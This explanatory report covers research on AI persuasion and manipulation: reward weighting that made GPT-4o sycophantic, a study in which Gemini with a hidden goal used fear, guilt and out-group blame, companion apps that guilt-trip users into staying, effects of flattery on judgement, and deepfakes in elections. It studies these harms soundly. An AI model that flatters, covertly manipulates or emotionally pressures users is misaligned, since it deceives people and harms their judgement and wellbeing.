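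OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that training adds up two scores:

total reward = main score + w × user rating

Suppose a frank reply has a main score of 0.8 and a user rating of 0.5, while a flattering one has a main score of 0.6 and a user rating of 0.9. If the weight on the user rating, w, is 0.2, the frank reply's total is higher, at 0.90 to 0.78. If w is 1, the flattering reply's total is higher, at 1.5 to 1.3. The change in weight alone reverses the outcome, since the main scores and user ratings stay the same. OpenAI's account does not include the actual weights.

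*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in trials had responded well. Those trials relied on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause the problem, so a good result was not an independent check.

This explanation comes from OpenAI, and no outside researcher has repeated the training with and without the new reward. User ratings are also unlikely to be the only cause of sycophancy. Williams and colleagues note that earlier research had already found it in language models, with some evidence that training on human feedback contributes. They say it is unclear how much comes from that feedback and how much from the original training text.

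OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But a longer horizon also gives a system more opportunity to change people, as it did in the simulation of recommender systems. Whether this change is safer depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction, since users who have come to depend on a chatbot may also say they are satisfied with it.

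The episode shows that training on user feedback can make a deployed chatbot more sycophantic, with side effects its developer did not intend. It does not show that the chatbot learned to change users' beliefs. Ratings record whether people liked a reply, and OpenAI has not reported measuring users' beliefs before and after they used the chatbot. None of the studies described here shows a deployed system learning from its users how to change their beliefs. To demonstrate that, researchers would need to train otherwise identical versions of a chatbot with and without user feedback, randomly assign people to them, and measure their opinions before and after use.

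## Can AI systems work on emotions as well as opinions?

Bengio's argument covers emotions as well as beliefs. In the town with the flood-defence tax, a chatbot might frighten the resident to win an argument. She might become attached to it as a companion and so give its view of the tax more weight than a stranger's. Or it might flatter her until she stops checking whether her own view makes sense. A chatbot can do any of these without the others, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

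### Using fear and guilt to win an argument

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues tested emotional pressure most directly. Participants stated a view, learned more about the subject and then stated their view again. The experiments covered three domains:

- **Public policy:** participants judged a policy, and could then offer to sign a petition or donate part of their bonus.
- **Finance:** they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a bonus payment on their choice.
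- **Health:** they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. In half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative cues. In the other half, they gave it the goal without the cues and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

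Another language model then checked every reply in the public policy conversations for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or maligning an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The model used at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal and no such instruction. The most common cues were appeals to fear, maligning an out-group and appeals to guilt.

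The next table covers people who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards. It gives the share who had changed sides by the end, calculated from the study's published counts and odds ratios.

| Domain | Read cards | Model with a hidden goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

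On public policy, the two versions of the model did not differ significantly in their effect on beliefs or actions, even though the manipulative version used cues in more than three times as many replies. About 40% of participants offered to sign a petition after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 39% for the other version and 34% for the cards.

Researchers therefore need to measure how often manipulation occurs separately from how well it works. A developer who counted only cues would conclude that one version was over three times as dangerous as the other. If the developer measured only opinions, the two models would look nearly equal, even though one produced far more attempts to get around people's reasoning.

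Manipulation may still make AI systems more persuasive. On health, the version with manipulative instructions changed significantly more minds than the other version, and on finance it was better at strengthening people's existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues did not count cues in those domains, so we can't tell whether the cues made the difference. The ban on inventing information, which applied to only one version, might also have contributed.

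People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the user's surroundings. These correlations don't show that frightening people backfires, because the model may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting.

The model's advantage over the cards was largest in finance and smallest in health. The health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable, possibly because of built-in restrictions on health advice. Safety test results in one domain are therefore a poor guide to results in another.

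Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American results were often alike. On policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to sign, donate or pay, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons pooled people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so the differences may reflect how people in each country generally respond to such requests rather than a special susceptibility to AI.

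The cue counts are approximate because the model that did the counting was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. The large gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is more reliable than either figure.

### When a companion won't say goodbye

Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship, where emotional appeals can draw on a relationship. Apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and many earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertisements, so they profit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when a user tries to leave.

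Researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations. Software can use a farewell to detect when a user is about to leave.

The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and sent a farewell, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the farewell used at least one manipulative tactic, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, or hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to promote wellness, produced no manipulative replies.

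The audit does not prove that the companies designed this behaviour. Users create the characters on Character.ai, for instance, and a model could learn clingy farewells from fiction in its training text. But Flourish shows that a companion app can work without them.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Software chose the companion's reply at random, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

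| Companion's reply to the farewell | Average further messages | Average further time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| There is one more thing it wants to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| It grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 |
| The user is leaving without giving an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 |

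De Freitas and colleagues report increases of up to 14 times. The ratio is so high because people who got an ordinary goodbye hardly ever wrote again. The most effective reply extended the conversation by a little over 80 seconds.

Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, while guilt and enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply from the chatbot. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, with some reassuring the chatbot.

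Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the promise of one more thing worked equally well after a five-minute conversation and a 15-minute one. The tactic seems to exploit ordinary curiosity and politeness, which don't require attachment. A plea such as "I exist solely for you" might work better on someone who had confided in a companion for a year, but these participants had only just met theirs.

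The risk of annoying customers may discourage companies from using some of these tactics, but not the most effective one, the promise of one more thing. In a fourth experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Needy and coercive replies had average ratings of at least 70 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye. The promise of one more thing averaged 43, about the same as the neutral goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a later summary of the research, reports that people who perceive an intention to manipulate are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

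### Attachment, dependence and loneliness

Some users form strong attachments to AI companions. De Freitas and colleagues note that users described reactions resembling grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that in earlier research by De Freitas, about half of Replika users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

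Such attachment seems much rarer among users of general-purpose chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in early 2025, so that would be about 600,000 people.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. In a separate sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text.

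Speaking aloud may make people more emotional, or people who want company may choose to speak. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* by randomly assigning 981 adults to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They also assigned participants personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

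For the same amount of use, people in the voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people in the text group. Loneliness differed by only 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. People who discussed personal topics were a little lonelier than those who could choose any topic, but they were also less dependent, although one might expect confiding in a chatbot to increase dependence.

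However, comparing people with equal use leaves out the expressive voice's effect on how long they talked. Participants spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. The voice's apparent benefits faded as daily use increased.

People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it at the end of the trial. Fang and colleagues set a daily minimum but let people choose how much more time to spend, so this is a correlation. They adjusted for how lonely each person had been at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and use the chatbot more as a result. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the fall may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

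Longer surveys have the same difficulty. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, but only 439 answered a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research suggesting that people turn to a companion because they are lonely, and that continued use then deepens their isolation. If so, loneliness is both a cause and an effect of heavy use, and correlations can't easily separate the two.

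Companions can also help. Experiments summarised in the same paper found that talking to one can temporarily reduce loneliness, especially when users feel heard, and that structured mental health programmes with a chatbot can reduce anxiety. The relief may not build up over time. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on people's loneliness or relationships.

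In the summer of 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and met more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and wider well-being did not change significantly.

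More than four-fifths of these participants mainly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Without it, some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. A chatbot can apparently reduce human contact without any emotional bond, just by answering questions people used to ask each other. The effect is small, and uneven dropout makes it less certain. About 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, but Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this.

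Attachment would matter for Bengio's argument if it made people easier to persuade. That is plausible, since people often trust friends more than strangers, but none of these trials tested it. They measured loneliness, dependence and social contact, and none had a long-term AI companion argue for a political position.

### What flattery does to judgement

A single conversation with a sycophantic model can change how people see a dispute. In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants considered a conflict with another person and received either sycophantic or non-sycophantic replies. Sycophantic replies reduced participants' willingness to repair the conflict by 28% when the chat was hypothetical and by 10% when they talked to the model live.

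The live result is the better guide to ordinary use, but it measures what people said they would do, not whether they apologised. Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may explain the effect. If the resident has fallen out with a neighbour over the flood tax, a chatbot could make reconciliation less likely by discussing only her side of the quarrel.

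Flattery can also make people more certain than the evidence justifies. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains mathematically how this happens even to someone who reasons perfectly. In its analysis, the sycophantic system shows users examples that fit their hypothesis instead of a fair sample of the world.

Suppose that someone is trying to guess a rule about whole numbers from 1 to 100. She suspects that it allows only even numbers, but it actually allows all of them. At first she considers the two rules equally likely. She asks a chatbot for examples, and it gives her five even numbers because those match her suspicion. Any particular even number has a 1 in 50 chance of coming up under her rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the true one, so every example doubles the odds in favour of her rule:

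odds after five examples = 1 × 2⁵ = 32 to 1

She is now 97% sure of a false rule. Every example was genuine, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the conversation. A fair sample of five would have included an odd number 97% of the time, and one odd number would have disproved her rule. Her 97% confidence assumes that she thinks the examples are a fair sample. If she knew that the chatbot had picked them to agree with her, they would give her no reason to become more confident.

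The paper also describes an experiment with number rules. Participants who received random sequences, unlike those who received sycophantic replies, had to deal with numbers that fitted the true rule but contradicted their expectations.

The usual measure of persuasion could miss this kind of influence. If a chatbot agrees with everyone, support for the flood tax might rise by 5 points among supporters and fall by 5 among opponents. With equal numbers on each side, the average effect would be zero, though the town would be more divided. The consequences may be worse for people who are already unwell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites emerging research in which chatbots encouraged delusional thinking.

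Warmth is different from sycophancy, because a friendly chatbot can still correct its user, but experiments don't always separate the two. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in everyday tasks, one set of instructions is for the model to be warm and supportive but also to play down its doubts. Another is for it to agree with users and back down whenever they object. If people made worse decisions under the first set, the cause could be the hidden doubts rather than the friendly tone.

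People might prefer a sycophantic chatbot to an argumentative one only because they dislike arguments, so *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several points of view. Two of its studies also included a chatbot that challenged users. Over time, the sycophantic chatbot made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. Flattery may therefore add to isolation if friends who sometimes disagree start to seem like hard work.

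## Are generated images, voices and videos more convincing than text?

Nearly all the persuasion experiments described so far used text, but Bengio's argument also covers images, sound and video. Many people fear these more because a video, unlike a paragraph, seems to record something that happened. They often don't distinguish between whether viewers can tell that a clip is fake and whether it changes viewers' opinions. A fake can fool viewers without changing their opinions, and it may damage a politician's reputation even among people who doubt that it is real.

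### Can people spot a fake?

Xue, Qian and colleagues tested 973 American adults in November 2025 for *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026). Each person watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them genuine and half made with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They had predicted about that score, but on average they also ranked themselves above 63% of Americans. Those whose confidence most exceeded their accuracy were more likely to judge clips genuine and to say they would share them.

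Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found a similar accuracy of 60% among 87 viewers, again with silent clips. The viewers recognised 79% of the clips that animated a still image as fake, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had generated from a written description. They also called 36% of the genuine clips fake, so although they missed most of the Veo 3 clips, they still suspected them slightly more often than genuine footage. The study used only six Veo 3 clips, and designers had picked the best of several attempts at each, so a different selection could have given a different figure.

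Viewers did better in *FakeParts* (2025), where 80 people classified 75.3% of clips correctly. Some fakes were easy to spot because their style was obviously artificial, while videos from Google's Veo 2 were harder because their motion was more coherent. Veo 3 has since replaced Veo 2 and can also generate matching sound. The experiments used different clips, so the gap between 75% and 60% does not measure how much the generators improved. The newest generators in any of these tests date from 2025, and their successors' videos are probably harder to detect.

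Half the clips in the two Veo 3 experiments were fake. If only 10 of every 100 clips in a feed were fake, a viewer who performed like the average viewer in the test by Sarfraz and colleagues would identify about 6 of the 10 fakes but also mistake about 32 of the 90 genuine clips for fakes. Most of the clips this viewer judged fake would therefore be real.

People are no better at recognising cloned voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker about four times in five, and recognised an AI voice as artificial only about three times in five. In most experiments with voice clones, accuracy is between 60% and 80%, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), though in some it is much lower. The lowest figure, 16%, is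 for recordings that mixed real and fake speech. Video was also harder to judge when it mixed real and fake material. In the test by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers recognised only 49% of the clips in which software had extended real footage beyond its original frame.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners judged whether the voices in 16 recordings of scam calls were AI or human. They got an average of 6 right, which is worse than guessing. They showed almost no ability to tell the two apart, so a few misleading recordings may explain the low score better than the idea that AI voices sound more human than real ones. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports an experiment that tested this idea. Under some conditions listeners could not tell AI voices from real ones, but overall they did not judge AI voices to be human more often than real voices. The same paper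 notes that in experiments with still pictures, people have judged generated faces to be real more often than photographs of real faces.

A voice recording also gives people less to check than a video does. A video generator has to keep faces, hands, shadows and movement consistent between frames, and match the lips to the words when someone speaks. A viewer can pause and look for mistakes in any of these. For speech, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists the useful clues as pitch, pauses, audible breathing, sound quality and the small bursts of air in certain consonants. A bad telephone line can hide most of them, and few people find a bad line suspicious.

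Sound helps people spot fake videos, but much less when the fake voice is convincing. In an early version of an MIT experiment with real and fabricated political speeches, people were right 57% of the time when they read a transcript, 66% when they watched a subtitled video and 82% when they also heard the sound, as The Next Web reported in *Deepfakes study finds doctored text is more deceptive than phony video*. The later paper by Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, reports five experiments with 2,215 people, in which fakes were harder to spot when the best text-to-speech software produced the voice. Practice may not make up for this. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did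 not make the listeners more accurate.

### The same lie as text, sound and video

Testing whether a fake video persuades better than text requires presenting the same false claim in each medium. Barari, Lucas and Munger ran such a test in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, using a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans in the autumn of 2020. They worked with a professional impersonator of Senator Elizabeth Warren to create fake scandals in which she appeared to say something damaging. Some participants scrolled through a feed of real political news that also contained the scandal as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text report or an openly acted skit. Others saw a genuine attack advertisement, or nothing about a scandal.

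The deepfake video deceived 42% of viewers, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Nieman Lab, reporting on an earlier draft with slightly different figures, wrote that 30% of people thought the impersonator's skit was probably real. A plausible story and a good impersonator were therefore enough to produce much of the belief in the video, without deepfake technology.

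The video also made people feel colder towards Warren, by 4.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with people who saw no scandal. The attack advertisement's effect was not significantly smaller. In the draft, the deepfake lowered feelings by 2.9 points more than text and 2.6 points more than audio, and the researchers treated both gaps as no difference. But the statistics for the comparison with text are consistent with anything from no difference to an extra 6 points of damage. The evidence that video is no more hurtful than text is therefore weaker than the evidence that it is no more believable.

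In a second task, the same participants tried to separate genuine political clips from deepfakes. Only 21% recognised as fake a clip in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, but 89% recognised one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation. A more scandalous fake could do more damage if people believed it, but its content also makes them suspicious. People who knew a lot about politics were no better than others at noticing the false scandal in the ordinary feed, but they did best once told to look for fakes. Participants in the tests of Sora 2 and Veo 3 were also told what to look for, so those tests probably overestimate how often people notice fakes in everyday use.

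*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) describes two large experiments with ordinary video. People were more likely to believe an event had happened when they saw it on video than when they read about it, but video had a much smaller advantage in changing their attitudes and intended behaviour. Barari's result may differ because the deepfakes of 2020 contained flaws that cancelled the usual advantage of video. If so, better generators should make fake video more believable than fake text, though the added effect on opinions might still be small, as it was in Wittenberg's experiments.

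A fake could also plant a false memory. For *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) had an undergraduate with no special training make the most convincing deepfakes he could of two Irish politicians. They then showed each of 443 people one of the invented scandals among true stories. The table compares their results, as reported in Hedrih's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (2025), with those of Barari and colleagues.

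| What researchers measured | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a false scandal about Elizabeth Warren | 42% | 44% | 42% |
| False memory of a scandal about an Irish politician | 6% | 14% | 14%, or 25% when the student used a paid service |

These figures suggest that sound and pictures make a false story more effective, and that the quality of the fake matters. But if the researchers divided the 443 people evenly among the four versions, the gap between 6% and 14% is only about nine people. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text. The fakes reduced people's stated willingness to vote for one of the politicians, Simon Harris, by up to 20%, but not for the other, Mary Lou McDonald.

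In an earlier experiment led by Murphy, nearly half the participants claimed to remember film remakes that never existed after watching deepfaked clips of them, but written descriptions worked equally well, according to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*. People may be more careful about a political scandal than about a film remake, which is harmless to misremember.

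Some fakes leave people unsure rather than misled. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* describes an experiment with a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Trump. The full video explains how the fake works. People who saw versions edited to hide the trick were no more likely to believe that Obama had said it than people who saw the full video, but they were much more likely to feel uncertain.

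### Influence without belief

*Beyond Credibility*, by Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, criticises much deepfake research for asking only whether people believe a video, which can miss its other effects. The best evidence for such effects comes from an experiment by a team led by Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam, described in Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). The team followed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands for a week in 2021. Some watched a genuine political speech. Others watched a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol, or one in which the moderate Dutch politician Sybrand Buma seemed to attack immigrants.

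Viewers found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Ratings fell most among the politicians' supporters, partly because opponents' ratings were already low. Viewers' opinions on the issues did not change. For example, the fake Pelosi speech did not make them more sympathetic to the rioters. By the end of the week, ratings had mostly recovered.

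These averages do not prove that the fakes influenced people who disbelieved them, because a minority who believed the clip could account for the whole drop. That explanation is less likely because fact-checks shown straight after the video further reduced belief in it but did not repair the politicians' reputations. If the drop came only from believers, convincing some of them that the clip was fake should have reversed part of it. But people may form an impression while watching and not fully revise it after a correction. A stronger test would label the clip as fake before anyone saw it.

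Several mechanisms could produce such an effect. Suppose an opponent of the flood-defence tax posts a fake video of the mayor laughing at flooded homes, and the resident realises it is fake. She may still find the scene easy to picture, and in a few months she may remember the mayor's laughter but forget where she saw it. If vividness works this way, video should create more false memories than text, and the gap should widen with time. Murphy's team tested the first prediction in two experiments, with mixed results. They could not test the second properly because they told participants the truth. When they followed up 300 people, they found no lasting effect on beliefs or memories.

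Repetition might also make a deepfake more powerful, since a familiar claim can start to feel true. Hameleers and colleagues tested this by showing some participants the same deepfake twice within a week. The second viewing further lowered the American participants' opinion of Pelosi, but it did not make the video more believable. This is evidence against familiarity as the cause of the damage, although a campaign could show people a deepfake many more times.

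The resident may instead associate the mayor's face with the disgust she felt while watching. If so, her feelings about the mayor should worsen while her opinion of the tax stays the same, and learning that the clip was fake should not fully repair the mayor's reputation. The Amsterdam results match both predictions, but they do not establish that this association is the cause, because the researchers did not compare the offensive deepfakes with inoffensive ones.

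Ridicule can work without deception. The resident might laugh at an absurd video of the mayor and respect him less, even with "fake" printed across the screen. If so, a labelled, obviously absurd clip should lower the resident's respect for the mayor more than the same joke in writing. None of the experiments described here tested this. That is a serious gap because most political deepfakes in one large database were not meant to mislead anyone, according to Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes*. In one advertisement from the 2026 American midterm campaigns, an AI-generated Senator John Cornyn dances with a Democratic congresswoman, and small print at the end calls some of the content satire. Political strategists quoted in The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* consider AI-generated videos persuasive but offer no measurements.

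### Arguing with a voice or a face

All the fakes in these experiments were recordings, which can't respond to objections. A talking avatar could look and sound like a person while also holding the kind of conversation that makes chatbots persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares text chatbots with recorded videos of human advocates, but such comparisons can't isolate the effect of a face or voice, because the medium, the speaker and the chance to reply all differ.

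The closest test is *Whale You Go Green?* by Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026). They randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainable shopping with a text chatbot or one of four avatars that spoke in real time, or to have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actress Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. Participants made hypothetical choices between products before and after the conversation. All four avatars increased sustainable choices more than the text chatbot did. They did not differ significantly from one another, so the effect apparently did not require a famous person.

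However, the text chatbot had hardly any effect on these choices. In the researchers' model, the avatars' advantage over it (0.40 to 0.60) was almost identical to their advantage over no conversation (0.40 to 0.61). Both the chatbot and the avatars had instructions to make one comparison between types of packaging and otherwise give figures only on request, whereas the persuasive chatbots in the political experiments supplied as many facts as they could. The avatars' advantage may therefore not apply to a text chatbot that argues hard. Avatars also had less influence on broader environmental attitudes, where only the whale did significantly better than no conversation.

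*Future You* (2025) describes a smaller experiment in which people talked to an AI version of their older selves. Persuasion did not differ significantly between text, voice and avatar, but with 92 people in four groups, the experiment could have missed small or moderate differences.

There is even less evidence on speech about politics and other debated subjects. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue aloud with 24 people about questions such as whether social media make people stupid. These conversations changed the participants' opinions more than a conversation on an unrelated topic did. However, participants could also read a transcript as they listened, and the researchers did not compare speech with text.

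A voice might build trust, but it would also slow the chatbot down. The unrestricted chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026 typically replied in 294 words. Speaking that many would take about two minutes at an ordinary rate of 150 words a minute, and many listeners would interrupt before the end. The loss in persuasiveness might not be large, though. Limiting typed chatbots to 55 words every 90 seconds made them 4.2 points less persuasive, and a speaking chatbot could say about four times as much in that time. If the amount of information explains most of a chatbot's persuasiveness, a voice or face could make up for the slower pace by adding less than 4.2 points. No experiment described here shows whether it would.

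## What has generated content done in elections so far?

Effects found in experiments may shrink or disappear in a real election, and researchers can't rerun an election without the generated content to check. But they can establish what content people generated, roughly how many others saw it, and who won.

### Fake recordings of candidates

The most famous case is a recording that spread on Facebook two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the election by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said it was fake. Slovakia bans campaigning in the last 48 hours before a vote, which made the recording harder to rebut. Robert Fico's party Smer then beat Šimečka's, and some news reports called the vote the first election swung by a deepfake.

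The recording could have decided which party came first, but this is unlikely. Smer won 22.9% of the vote and Progressive Slovakia 18.0%, so about one voter in 40 would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer within two days, or one in 20 would have had to leave Progressive Slovakia for some other party. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) points to other reasons why Slovak voters were receptive to such stories, including low trust in institutions and politicians who spread false claims themselves.

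In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. The state's attorney general estimated the number of calls at between 5,000 and 25,000. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording, and later said he had wanted to warn the country about AI. Biden won about 64% of the vote, even though his supporters had to write in his name. If 25,000 people had heard the message and one in 50 had stayed at home because of it, he would have lost 500 votes.

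A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake television news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote.

The New Hampshire and Irish fakes could work by making supporters believe for a day or so that voting was pointless, without changing anyone's opinion of a candidate. A survey of political attitudes would not detect this effect. Timing also matters for fakes that attack a reputation, because the damage in the Amsterdam experiment had mostly faded within a week. A forger therefore gains most by releasing such a fake just before the polls open.

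### AI advertising in the American midterms of 2026

By 2026, many of the most widely reported fakes were advertisements that parties and campaigns released under their own names. The best count of these advertisements is by the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) covers advertisements that carry an AI disclaimer, that journalists or the tracking firm AdImpact have identified as AI-made, or that the group's own staff have flagged and confirmed. It also includes AdImpact's estimate of what sponsors spent on each one.

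Press reports give totals that seem to conflict, but they come from successive editions of the same running count:

| Count | Advertisements | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| To 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million |
| Last count before the vote on 3 November | Nearly 300 | Over $187 million |

On 6 October, Salon published Franz and Ridout (2026), *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, in which the project's directors still used the September figure. The project released the $137 million figure nine days later. It had found less than $50,000 of spending for 2024.

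Sources also disagree about the Republican share. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) attributes 90% of the advertisements to Republican-affiliated groups, whereas *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US* (UA.News), relaying a CNBC report, attributes more than 90% of the spending to them. The spending figure must be the right one. In October, Republicans accounted for 81% of the advertisements, or about 178 of 220, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). To reach 90% of 300 advertisements, they would have needed 92 more, but the total grew by only about 80. A rise in their share of spending from 88% to just over 90% is arithmetically possible.

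These sums mostly measure the cost of showing advertisements, and an advertisement counts in full even if AI supplied only part of it. Rogelberg notes that the uses range from replacing stock footage, such as a handshake, to creating a candidate's likeness. The total is therefore much larger than spending on deepfakes. It also undercounts AI use. The project's co-director, Michael Franz, explains in Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that his team catches the obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. The total leaves out most written material too. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a survey of political consultants in which 83% used AI tools for work at least weekly, up from 59% a year earlier. Consultants have used such tools for scripts, data analysis and fundraising emails.

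AI advertisements were also a small part of the campaign. In September, Franz expected advertising for Congress and governorships to cost close to $6 billion, according to WSHU's *2026 midterm elections on track for record political ad spending, report finds* (2026). A broader total had passed $10 billion by mid-October, according to NPR's *Midterm ad spending climbed over $10 billion this week* (2026). The $187 million is about 3% of the first figure and less than 2% of the second.

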